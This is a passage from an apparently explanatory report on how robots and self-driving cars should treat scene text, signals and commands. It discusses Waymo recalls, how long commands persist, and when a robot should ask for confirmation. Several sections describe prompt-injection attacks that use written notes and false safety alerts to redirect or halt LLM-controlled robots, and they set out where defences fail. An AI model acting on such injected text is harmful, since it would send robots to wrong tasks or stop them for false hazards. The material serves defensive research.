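| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The study summarises these results as 75–100% effectiveness for defensive prompting, 85–100% for verification and 100% for masking. Effectiveness here is the relative fall in successful attacks:

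effectiveness = 1 − (success rate with the defence ÷ success rate without it)

With defensive prompting, notes succeeded against GPT-4o in 6.7% of trials, down from 27.0%, a relative reduction of about 75% (1 − 6.7/27.0). For Qwen, the 100% reduction is a fall from 5% to zero.

Even with the warning, two of the notes fooled GPT-4o every time when the operator's command stated the full rule. An attacker can choose which note to use, so these worst cases matter more than the 6.7% average.

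Verification has a different weakness. The checker receives the same picture, so the same note can mislead it. Most of the remaining failures involved notes that claimed authority. A checker given only the command and the plan could not be misled by the note, but it would also miss a plan that no longer suited the scene.

Masking the text stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but the notes in those trials were clearly printed and always lay in the same place. Faint text on a busy background would be harder for the masking software to find.

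None of the defences reduced the models' accuracy when the table held only the harmless greeting, but sorting fruit requires no reading. A pharmacy robot that covers all writing can't tell two white bottles apart. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the defences could interfere with tasks that depend on shelf labels, food packaging or medicine labels.

### Wet paint and a picture

Some text in a scene should change what the robot does, even though the operator never mentioned it. But the robot receives useful warnings and misleading instructions through the same camera, and the image doesn't show which is which. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem *trust boundary confusion*.

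In one demonstration, GPT-4o controls a small robot arm. A user asks the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten note warning that the paint is wet and the toy should not be touched. The arm moves the toy anyway. In a second scene, the arm refuses a reasonable request because a nearby artwork includes the word "stop". Masking the text would prevent the second error, but it would also ensure that the arm missed warnings like the one about the wet paint.

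Chang and colleagues propose splitting the work into three requests to the model:

1. **Observe.** The model lists all the text and symbols in the picture, without planning anything.
2. **Judge.** It compares them with the user's request and with safety rules for the setting, and decides whether the text is a legitimate constraint or a distraction.
3. **Plan.** If the text is legitimate, the model plans according to it. If not, the software tells the model to ignore the text and follow the user.

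In single demonstrations of this method, the arm raised an alert about the paint and boxed the toy beside the artwork. The larger tests used seven models on edited pictures, for household robot tasks and image editing. A model counted as following a text if its plan was closer to the text's instruction than to the user's.

The most detailed comparison comes from image editing with GPT-4o, where the helpful texts were notices such as a copyright warning. With no defence, the model followed 7.8% of simple misleading texts and 55.9% of helpful ones. A filter that removed every visible instruction reduced both figures to zero. With the three-step method, the model followed 1.1% of the misleading texts and 99.0% of the helpful ones. Across seven styles of text, the model using this method followed at most 5.3% of the misleading ones and at least 80.7% of the helpful ones.

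Most models needed both of the first two steps. When Chang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro list the text without judging it, the model followed 36.0% of misleading texts, up from 5.5% with no defence. Drawing a model's attention to text can evidently make it more likely to follow that text. The full method worked less well with one small model, DeepSeek-VL, which followed only 38% of helpful texts. Across both settings, all the models using the full method followed an average of about 2.5% of misleading texts.

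The method makes three requests instead of one, so it is slower, which matters for a moving car. The judge also reads the misleading text, so false claims that the task was already complete remained a threat. And if the judge accepts a text as legitimate, the planner drops the user's request and works from the text alone, so a single wrong judgment lets misleading text determine the whole task. It would be safer to keep the request and add the text as a restriction, so that the wet-paint note could stop the arm from touching the toy but could never give it a different job.

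### What scene text should be allowed to change

The evidence supports a rule that works without detecting malicious text. A robot may use text in the scene as information or as a reason for caution, but should not treat it alone as authorisation for a new task. The robot can use a label to find the medicine bottle, or pause because of a wet-paint note, but it should not switch to a different basket because of a note on the sorting table, even if the note is presented as an official order.

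*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes software that enforces such a rule outside the model. In its example, a hospital robot has to take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a notice saying that the station is closed and packages should go to another one. A check for physical safety would approve the new route because it is free of obstacles, even though the medicine would go to the wrong place.

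In their design, the operator first approves and digitally signs a list of what the mission allows, including the robot, objects, places, actions and time limit. The model can propose any plan. Before each action, one program compares it with the signed list and another checks that it is physically safe, and the robot acts only if both checks pass. The software also labels each piece of information with its source. Text from the camera can describe the corridor but can't change the destination. If the station really is closed, the robot can ask the operator for a newly signed mission.

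In 240 trials with two models, the planners followed a misleading instruction 109 times, and the authorisation program rejected all 109 of the resulting actions. The design nearly guarantees this result, since the program only has to check whether an action is on the signed list. It would be more useful to know how often the program blocks legitimate work. Chepuri and Srivastava have yet to test it in a full simulator or on a robot. The list can also be too broad. If a mission allows delivery to any nurse station, the notice could still redirect the package.

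Attackers can also abuse the other half of the rule, that text may make a robot more cautious. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) fed short false safety alerts to four models through a simulated robot's audio transcript. The alerts stopped the robot in up to 98.3% of trials, depending on the model and conditions. Of the seven sets of defensive instructions they tried, every one that reduced the false stops also made the model less responsive to real hazards. They tested sound, but a robot that halts for any printed warning would have the same problem, as the arm beside the artwork did.

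Their results also suggest a partial remedy. False alerts about things a camera could check, such as a spill on the floor, rarely worked, while a false report of a fault inside a motor worked more often. A robot can therefore slow down when it reads a warning, look for the hazard with its other sensors, and tell the operator if it finds nothing. Some warnings can't be checked this way. Wet paint may look dry, for example, so the robot should wait a few minutes rather than risk ruining the toy.

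Many road signs fit the rule, even though they exist to give instructions. A "Road Closed" sign removes an option, and a stop sign adds a restriction. In Chang and colleagues' edited street scenes, an unprotected model drove past a "Road Closed" sign but turned right because of an arrow on a billboard. Under the rule, the car should stop for the "Road Closed" sign and ignore the billboard, because the billboard doesn't report a hazard or restrict the car's route.

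A detour sign is harder, since it sends the car down a street that wasn't in its plan. But the passenger asked for a destination, not particular streets, and the car's designers decided beforehand that it should follow official detours. Those two decisions authorise the detour, and the sign only indicates where they apply. The car has to recognise an official sign by more than its words, such as by its shape, its position and the cones around it. Somebody could forge all of these. A car that follows a forged detour while still watching for obstacles will usually lose some time, but its destination won't change.

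Signs that permit something need the most care. A higher speed limit loosens a restriction, so the car should treat it as a maximum and compare it with its map. An obstacle that the car can detect should outweigh any sign, and GPT-4o got this wrong in front of the parked vehicle. Burbano and colleagues point out that neither of the simple remedies works well on public streets. A car can't require proof of every sign's origin, and if it ignores all text, it will also ignore a road worker holding up a sign. In that case, the car has to judge the person's role as well as the words.

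## How long a command lasts

*Command persistence* is how long a command stays in force after the robot last saw or heard it. A self-driving car can correctly stop for a police officer's raised palm, then drive on and crash seconds later because a truck blocked its view of the officer and its software treated the command as over.

Most gestures are brief, but people expect their effect to last. A traffic officer who has stopped one lane doesn't keep a palm raised while dealing with another. A recogniser that uses only the current image will report no signal as soon as the officer lowers the arm or disappears behind a vehicle. Other software then has to decide whether the command has ended or the signal is just hidden from the camera.

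### An officer hidden by cross-traffic

On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a driverless Waymo taxi to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's recall filing, cross-traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

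Waymo filed the recall, numbered 26E087, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, on 19 November 2026. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 4,488 vehicles, apparently the company's whole driverless fleet. The cars stayed in service because Waymo had already updated their software. The update began in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November.

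Waymo has said little in public about what it changed. The update is meant to help the cars respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency personnel at intersections, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. That doesn't explain whether a car now retains a stop command from an officer it can't see, for how long, or what ends the command. AutoSpies concludes that the car "apparently forgot" the order, but the software may instead have kept the order and given it too little weight once the road looked empty. Longer memory would fix the problem only if the car had forgotten the order.

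Waymo had probably reported the same crash to NHTSA in May. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), a copy on a crash-tracking site, describes a collision in Austin that month. A Waymo heading west stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, and moved off after the cross-traffic cleared. A southbound car then entered at an officer's direction. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the cars collided. The report lists a speed of 8 mph and no injuries, and both cars needed towing.

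The month, the officers and the order of events all match the recall. The match is unconfirmed, though, because the public copy omits the day and the narrative doesn't mention a signal to stop or an officer hidden from view. Without the signal and the hidden officer, the crash looks like an ordinary failure to give way, so anyone searching such reports for forgotten commands would probably miss it.

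If the two accounts do describe one crash, the intersection was empty because the officer was about to let another car through, so the gap in traffic was misleading. The taxi's collision avoidance slowed it for the other car but didn't prevent the crash. Officers stop traffic partly because they can see vehicles that drivers can't, so a car that relies on its own view after losing sight of the officer loses that protection.

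### A school bus that was still signalling

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the signals end. In the failures behind an earlier Waymo recall, 25E084, some cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Better memory would not have prevented this, because the stop signal was still active when the cars moved.

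NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December 2025, explains the cause. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited, its software could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move. The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. The problem began with a software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions.

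Waymo's first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected driving systems between 5 and 17 November. The company counted 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. With the new software, a car no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for the bus.

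A stop command therefore needs high priority as well as long duration. Here, a change to the prediction software weakened the stop, although recognition of the bus's signals was not at fault. A separate program that prevents the car from passing while the bus's lights are flashing would be less affected by such changes. It would resemble the authorisation check that Chepuri and Srivastava placed outside their robot's planner. The company would still have to retest the stop after every software release.

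Waymo points out in the filing that the cars' sensors could still detect people while they passed a bus. That reduces the risk, but a bus can hide a child from the sensors until the child steps into the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 illegal passings. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus.

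NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October 2025, after a media report about a single incident. Its opening summary describes a car that stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to students getting off. NHTSA's letter to Waymo that December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), calls this a failure to "stop and remain stopped". By that standard, a car fails if it recognises the bus and brakes correctly but leaves ten seconds too soon.

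The Austin district counted at least five more violations after Waymo told it about the software update. Some of those might have involved cars that hadn't yet been updated, since the rollout took nearly two weeks. That delay can't explain violations the following year, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

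That count doesn't show that the fix was useless. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix lasted about a year, so even a much lower rate could produce more violations in total. NHTSA would need to compare violations with the number of times cars met a stopped bus. It would also need to separate causes, because a car can pass a bus without its software having determined that it was in the way.

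### Patrol cars and fallen tape

A robot can remember a command only if it treated the signal as a command. On 6 November 2026, the day Waymo finished its hand-signal update, the California Highway Patrol ran a traffic break on Interstate 280, holding up traffic to clear debris. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars typically turn on their lights and weave slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass. The weaving is itself the command, so no officer has to make a hand sign.

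A Waymo taxi reached the held traffic and tried to get through. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a video of the taxi edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. A patrol car swerved into the gap, and the taxi went back to waiting with the other traffic. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

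Unlike the failure in May, this one would not have been prevented by a longer memory for hand signals, because the patrol cars were right in front of the taxi. The software may have classed them as slow traffic to overtake, although a video can't show that. It could have used other evidence, such as the police lights ahead and the row of drivers who all stayed behind them. Once the software does recognise a traffic break, it should treat the gaps between patrol cars as closed until the police leave or reopen the road.

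Waymo filed a separate recall, 26E086, over cars that entered closed freeway lanes. When it filed, it had no software fix and had already taken its cars off freeways.

On 20 November, two weeks after the traffic break, a Waymo car encountered police at a crash scene in Phoenix. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reports that the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the intersection. But Waymo told the station that the empty car had stopped while an officer strung tape from a traffic pole to the bumper of a patrol vehicle. Waymo said the car inched forward after the tape came loose and fell to the road, then obeyed when the officer stepped in front of it and signalled "stop".

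Waymo has an interest in the milder version, but even in that version the car started moving when the tape fell, much as the car in May had moved after an officer disappeared from view. The officer had put up the tape to close the road, and the road was still closed after the tape fell. The hand signal worked in Phoenix, but the officer was standing directly in front of the car, so that result is little evidence of what the updated software does when something hides the officer.

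### The odds that a hidden stop still holds

A simple model shows how quickly an old signal loses its value as evidence. Suppose an officer's stop phases last 40 seconds on average and end at random, with the same chance of ending in every second. That chance is about 1 in 40, so the stop survives each second with a probability of about 97.5%, and survives ten seconds with a probability of about 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. For any length of time, the formula is

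P(t) = e^(−t/m)

where *t* is the time since the car last saw the officer, *m* is the average length of a stop phase, and *P(t)* is the probability that the stop still holds. These figures are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real officers.

The car can also see whether the junction is clear, which is some evidence of whether the stop still holds. Suppose the junction looks clear 30% of the time while the stop holds and 90% of the time once it has ended. If the junction looks clear after ten seconds, the weights are 0.78 × 0.3 = 0.234 for a stop that still holds and 0.22 × 0.9 = 0.198 for one that has ended, so the probability that it still holds is 54%.

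| Time since the car last saw the officer | Stop still holds | Stop still holds, given a clear junction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 78% | 54% |
| 30 seconds | 47% | 23% |
| 60 seconds | 22% | 9% |

Real officers don't end phases at random, and a long wait often means that the lane's turn is near. The model ignores this and treats a car that had waited two seconds when it lost sight of the officer the same as one that had waited 35. A designer could fit a better curve to recordings of officers at work, though it might not be accurate at a stadium car park or a crash scene.

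The model also doesn't account for why the officer is out of view. If moving cross-traffic is blocking the camera, the officer is presumably still letting that traffic through, so the stop command almost certainly still applies. The clock should start only when the cross-traffic ends. In the May crash, the vehicles that hid the officer were evidence that the car should stay stopped.

Even a 22% chance that the stop still applies is far too high to justify moving. If cars drove off after 60 seconds in 1,000 such situations, about 223 would be moving against a valid stop. If one in 20 of those moves ended in a collision, there would be about 11 collisions. Waiting another minute each time would add about 17 hours of delay spread over the 1,000 trips, and in most cases the view would probably return sooner.

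Longer timers don't solve the problem either. For the probability to fall to 1%, the car would have to block the lane for 40 × ln(100), or 184 seconds, and it would still be wrong in one case out of a hundred. It would learn more from one clear look at the officer than from waiting that long.

### Stop until released, go only while the signal is fresh

Under a safer rule, a stop lasts until somebody or something releases it, however long ago the car last detected the signal. Permission to go expires quickly, because the officer may have changed the signal since the car last detected it.

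If "go" phases last 20 seconds on average, the same formula gives a 61% chance that a ten-second-old wave still applies, and a 90% chance for one that is two seconds old. A car should therefore enter the junction only if it can see the officer still waving it on, or saw this a moment earlier. The wave gives permission to enter, so a car that loses sight of the officer halfway across should normally finish crossing rather than stop in the path of other traffic. A new "stop" or an obstacle ahead would override that.

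Crane operators already follow part of this rule, since they have to stop when they lose the signals they are working from.

To apply the rule, the software needs a record of each stop command that lists the lane it applies to, the person who gave it, when that person was last seen and the events that can end it. When the officer disappears from view, only the time since the last sighting changes. The designer has to decide beforehand which events count as a release.

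| What the car observes | Does it end the officer's stop? |
|---|---|
| The officer waves this lane on | Yes |
| Something hides the officer | No |
| The junction looks clear | No |
| The traffic light turns green | Not while officers are directing traffic |
| The driver behind sounds the horn | No |
| All the officers have left and the lights are working | Probably, but the car should check the scene first |
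| A remote assistant approves moving | Only if the car sees nothing that contradicts it |

The table includes the green light because drivers must obey an officer over the signals. The wave must also be for the car's own lane, since an officer who releases the opposite lane releases only that lane.

Some stops don't need a formal release. If a woman in a hospital corridor raises her palm so that she can cross in front of a delivery robot, the robot can see the whole reason for the stop, and it can usually tell when she has passed and the corridor is empty. But an officer who stops a robot at a junction may know about an ambulance two streets away. If the robot can't see why somebody stopped it, it shouldn't decide by itself that the reason no longer applies.

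### When nobody gives a release

A car that never releases a stop will sooner or later block the road, because officers leave without waving every car on, and some forget that the vehicle in front of them has no driver. Stopped robotaxis already cause trouble. Potter mentions a passenger who reported sitting behind a cluster of Waymos for 50 minutes. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, nearly 1,600 Waymo cars stood still for at least two minutes and people had to move more than 60 manually, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written summary of TechCrunch's reporting. This gives an idea of how a city is affected when many cars wait at once, although forgotten commands were not the cause.

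Persistent stops also make false triggers more disruptive. If a car mistakes a pedestrian's greeting for "stop" and drops the command after two seconds, hardly anyone will notice. If it waits for a release signal, it may wait indefinitely, because the pedestrian doesn't know they stopped it. The car should brake for any plausible stop signal, but hold the stop until release only when it has good evidence that the signaller is directing traffic. For a passer-by's raised palm, it can wait briefly, check for a hazard and continue if it finds none.

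**Timeouts** can usefully change how the car looks for an answer, but they are dangerous if they cancel the stop. A car might use a schedule like this one, whose times are again only illustrative.

| Time without a view of the officer | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 seconds | Stays where it is and keeps looking |
| 10 to 30 seconds | Looks for other officers and for signs that the lights are back in control |
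| 30 seconds | Asks a remote assistant and sends the pictures from before and after it lost sight of the officer |
| 2 minutes | Asks for a way to leave without crossing the junction |

The schedule never lets the car enter the junction just because time has passed. The times could be shorter where a stopped car blocks an ambulance, and longer in a quiet car park.

**Repositioning** means moving the car without doing what the stop was meant to prevent. An officer's "stop" at a junction usually means the car must not enter it, so the car can reverse a few metres or turn into a side street to clear the lane and still obey. In Phoenix, after the officer contacted Waymo's support line, the car backed up and left by another street. A car might also regain its view of the officer by shifting within its lane, but it shouldn't creep into the junction to do so.

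Repositioning can be risky, because sometimes an officer means that the car mustn't move at all, perhaps because somebody is lying behind it. At a crash scene, a car should not move to a better parking place on its own initiative. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to a kerb north of the crash site, where it waited for the police. This is described in an account of an ongoing investigation by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

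**Remote help** lets a person interpret a confusing scene, as long as enough assistants are free when many cars ask at once. But the assistant can wrongly end a stop. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and waited while it asked for help. Hernández Dalas (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxi fails to stop for school bus in Austin Texas* that the remote assistant told the car to proceed, and it illegally passed the bus.

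The car should therefore compare the assistant's answer with what its cameras still show. If they show an extended stop arm or an officer with a raised palm, the car should refuse to move and send the assistant a picture of the signal. When the officer is out of view, the car has nothing to compare the answer with, and the assistant may have the same blocked view. The assistant then needs another source, such as a call to the officers at the scene, before telling the car to go.

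## When a robot should ask before acting

Asking an operator to confirm a command can prevent a serious mistake. But it takes time, and the operator may approve the wrong thing, so a robot that asks about every command can do more harm than one that never asks.

### A rule for confirmation

Suppose a robot has interpreted a signal as a command to lower a load. It can act at once or ask first. The better choice depends on four quantities:

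- *p* is the chance that the interpretation is right.
- *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong interpretation.
- *c* is the cost of asking, mostly the operator's time and attention.
- *m* is the chance that the operator approves a wrong interpretation.

If the robot acts at once, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, it pays *c* every time and still makes the mistake whenever the interpretation is wrong and the operator approves it, so its expected loss is c + (1 − p)mL. Asking pays when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

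(1 − p)(1 − m)L > c

The left side is the expected loss that asking would prevent. *L* and *c* can be measured in money or minutes, as long as both use the same unit. The table shows three cases with p = 0.95 and c = 5.

| Loss from a mistake (L) | Chance of approving a mistake (m) | Expected loss prevented | Does asking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 2.25 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 45 | Yes |
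| 1,000 | 0.9 | 5 | No, it only breaks even |

When m is 0.1, asking is worthwhile if the harm from a mistake would exceed about 111. In the last row, the operator approves nearly everything out of habit, which makes asking worthless even though the possible harm is the same.

The rule also gives the confidence a robot needs before it acts without asking, which is 1 − c/[(1 − m)L]. With m at 0.1, that is 89% when the loss from a mistake, L, is 50 and 99.4% when it is 1,000. A robot that uses one confidence threshold for all commands will therefore ask too often about harmless ones or too rarely about dangerous ones.

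If a mistake would mean a loss of 1,000,000, the robot would need to be 99.9994% sure to act without asking. No recogniser described so far is nearly that reliable, so the robot should always ask. But even after the operator approves, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 5,000. The rule only compares asking with acting immediately. For an action this dangerous, the robot may do better to refuse or to require stronger confirmation than a "yes", such as a physical enabling switch.

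The rule also treats *c* as fixed, although waiting can itself do harm. If every minute of delay adds 10 to *c*, a question that takes *t* minutes to answer has *c* = 5 + 10*t*. In the second row of the table, asking is then worthwhile only if the answer arrives within four minutes. For a "stop", the delay is the main danger, so the robot should stop first and ask afterwards.

Because *p* also covers whether an operator meant the signal as a command, it is not the same as the recogniser's confidence score. The designer has to estimate *p* by comparing the robot's interpretations with what people wanted.

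### Weighing risk and uncertainty underwater

Sattar and Dudek's *Reducing Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction* (2010) describes a robot that estimates its uncertainty and the risk before deciding whether to ask. A diver gives the robot a short program, such as "forward, 9, left, 6, surface, execute", where the numbers set how long each movement lasts. The robot evaluates the program once it sees "execute".

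The robot estimates uncertainty with a hidden Markov model, the kind Yan and colleagues used to recognise operators by their movements. Here the hidden stages are the signs the diver meant, and the measurements are the signs the robot detected. The model includes how often programs begin with each sign, how often one sign follows another, and how often the robot mistakes each sign for another. The robot uses these to calculate how likely each possible program is.

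To estimate risk, the robot runs the program in a simulator. After each simulated command, small programs called assessors add to a running risk score based on how far the robot travels, how far it gets from the diver and how long the task takes. A robot that breaks down far from the diver in murky water may be lost, while one beside the diver is easy to recover. A longer task also keeps the diver underwater longer.

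The robot then combines the two estimates into a score:

τ = ρ(C, P)

*C* is the total cost, and the score τ rises with *C* and falls with *P*. Sattar and Dudek call *P* the uncertainty, but the formula only makes sense if *P* is the probability that the robot has read the program correctly, because otherwise the robot would ask less when it was less sure. The robot asks for confirmation if τ exceeds a threshold, the average cost of all the valid programs the diver might have meant.

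This differs from the rule above because *C* is the cost of carrying out the program, even if the diver meant every sign. A long trip can therefore prompt a question even when the robot has understood the command correctly. The threshold is also relative, so the robot can fail to ask when it should. Take τ as C divided by P, and suppose the robot is 96% sure of a program with a cost of 1,000, while the only alternative has a cost of 1,100. The score is 1,042 and the threshold is 1,050, so the robot starts a high-cost task without asking. An absolute measure of loss would avoid this.

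Ten people tried the method on a computer, drawing the signs with a mouse. Each of the 18 signs was a stroke in a different direction, and each direction covered only 20 degrees, so mistakes were easy to make. Each participant entered three programs three times, for 90 trials in total. When they entered the programs correctly, the robot asked them to confirm only the second, which sent it on the longest trip. Entering a program took about 50% longer when the robot asked for confirmation.

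One participant made several mistakes entering a program that should not have prompted a question if entered correctly. They set two movements to 27 seconds instead of 18 and told the robot to follow a target without first calibrating its tracker. These mistakes raised the estimated cost, so the robot asked for confirmation. The participant then noticed the mistakes and entered the program again.

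Sattar and Dudek conclude that confirmation reduced the overall cost of the robot's actions, but they don't report how many mistakes it prevented or compare the results with a group that received no questions. They also told participants beforehand whether to expect a question. An unexpected question therefore signaled that something had gone wrong, so participants probably read it more carefully than a working diver would. The robot didn't ask when it estimated that the costs of a program and its likely alternatives were low enough, so a program that ran without a question could still be wrong.

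Sattar and Dudek also tested the method on a real robot, Aqua2, in a pool and a lake. The robot asked for confirmation only before demanding tasks and carried out the others at once. The divers could see each recognised sign on a small display and could delete a program and start again, which Sattar and Dudek found especially important for people who also had to manage their diving equipment. Sattar and Dudek did not time these trials or collect other measurements.

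### Conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called KnowNo. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model may pick the wrong one with high confidence. KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns the model's unreliable confidence scores into a list of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

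The language model proposes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", which resembles the "none of these" option in goal inference. The model then gives each option a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1.

The robot's designers prepare a *calibration set* in advance, which consists of example situations where they know the right answer. For each example, they calculate

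κ = 1 − (the model's score for the right option)

A high κ means that the model gave the right option a low score. The cut-off, q, is set so that the right option passes often enough. With N examples and an acceptable failure rate ε, sort the κ values from lowest to highest, and q is the value whose position is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose there are nine examples and the designers accept a failure rate of 20%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth-smallest value. If the sorted values are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, q is 0.70. The robot then keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

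| Situation | Scores | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bowl clearly fits | Plastic 0.85, metal 0.10, others 0.05 | Plastic | Acts |
| Either bowl might fit | Plastic 0.55, metal 0.35, others 0.10 | Plastic, metal | Asks which one |

The method works because a new situation drawn from the same source as the nine examples is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The chance that its κ falls among the lowest eight is therefore at least 8 in 10, even if the model's scores are poor. A worse model leaves more options on the list, so the robot asks more often.

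In practice, Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter cut-off, so that a single calibration set would achieve the target rate with 99% probability. They tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food over several steps, aiming for a 75% success rate. They compared it with a simpler method, which adds options in order of confidence until their scores add up to a chosen total.

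| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Simpler method | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |

Asking nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than the simpler method for about the same result. But a robot that asked for help in 92% of trials still failed in about a quarter of them, a failure rate its target allowed. In a kitchen, a mobile robot asked in 67% of trials with KnowNo and 81% with the simpler method. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, without running the robot, the share of trials in which KnowNo asked for help rose to 86%. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the last two options whatever they were, and KnowNo compensated by asking more. Both language models are long out of date, but KnowNo doesn't depend on them.

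The guarantee covers the average over all situations, not each kind of action. If 10% of a robot's commands involve a knife, the robot could get all of those wrong and every other command right, and still meet a 90% target. The calculation doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. A designer could calibrate dangerous commands separately and set a lower failure rate for them, but that takes many examples. With N examples, the method can't guarantee a failure rate below 1/(N + 1) unless it keeps every option, so 400 examples allow about 0.25% at best. A rate of one in a million would take about a million examples. Ren and colleagues took an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples, and at that speed a million would take 3,750 hours.

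In some of the permitted failures, the robot acts on the wrong option without asking because it is the only one that passes the cut-off.

The guarantee does not hold when new situations differ from the calibration set, such as when the robot moves to another kitchen or somebody leaves a misleading note on the counter. It also assumes that the robot has correctly listed the objects and can carry out the chosen step. If the camera misses the metal bowl, the model's uncertainty estimate cannot account for it.

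The guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly, so *m* in the rule must be zero. If the kitchen robot asked in 67% of cases and the person answered one in ten of its questions wrongly, the success rate could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points. Ren and colleagues list human error among the things they would like to add.

### Approving out of habit

If a robot is right 95% of the time and asks about every command, "yes" is the correct answer to 19 questions out of 20. An operator who answers "yes" without reading the questions will save time and rarely notice a problem. If the robot is right 99.9% of the time, only one question in a thousand should be answered "no", and the operator has even less reason to read them. The more accurate robot still makes fewer mistakes overall, but the confirmation step does less to prevent them.

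Asking about harmless commands can therefore make the robot more dangerous when a command is serious. Suppose it receives 100 commands a day and misreads 5% of them. Five of the 100 are serious, and each mistake on those causes a loss of 1,000. Each mistake on the other 95 causes a loss of 50, and each question adds a loss of 5. Suppose also that the operator approves 10% of wrong interpretations when questions are rare and 90% when they are constant.

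| When the robot asks | Expected loss from mistakes | Cost of asking | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 487.50 | 0 | 487.50 |
| Only about serious commands | 262.50 | 25 | 287.50 |
| About every command | 438.75 | 500 | 938.75 |

These numbers are invented, and the last row depends heavily on the 90%. But even if the operator stayed as attentive as before, the time spent asking about every command would alone be a loss of 500, more than the expected loss from never asking.

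The value of *m* is the least certain part of the calculation. Ren and colleagues assumed that people would answer correctly, and Sattar and Dudek did not count wrong approvals. A designer could measure *m* by occasionally showing the operator a wrong interpretation, with the robot set to do nothing if the operator approves it. This takes many tests. Even if an operator rejects all 20 wrong interpretations in a test, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

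Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Dialogue Management in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 68 papers on robots that talk with people. In 24 of them, the robot can ask for confirmation. These robots often deliver things or make bookings, because such actions are hard to correct afterwards. They also note that unnecessary questions slow the conversation and frustrate users. Some designers therefore train their robots with a penalty for each question, which is one way to include *c*.

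Reimann and colleagues distinguish explicit confirmation, such as "Do you want me to lower the load?", from implicit confirmation, such as "I will now lower the load", which gives the person a chance to cancel. Implicit confirmation takes less effort, but it treats silence as approval, so it fails whenever the operator isn't paying attention. Suppose it takes 1 unit of effort instead of 5 and raises *m* from 0.1 to 0.5. If a mistake would cause a loss of 50 units, announcing the action prevents an expected loss of 1.25, which slightly outweighs the effort, but an explicit question isn't worthwhile. If a mistake would cause a loss of 1,000, the net gain is 24 from an announcement and 40 from an explicit question. A robot should therefore announce actions that carry moderate risks, but wait for an answer before serious ones.

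The form of the question may also affect *m*. An operator can answer "Proceed?" without knowing what the robot is about to do. A question such as "The plastic bowl or the metal one?" requires a choice, but a hurried person may pick whichever option comes first, so the robot should vary the order. The robot could also ask the operator to supply the most important detail, such as how far to lower the load. This question would take longer to answer but would be harder to answer without thinking.

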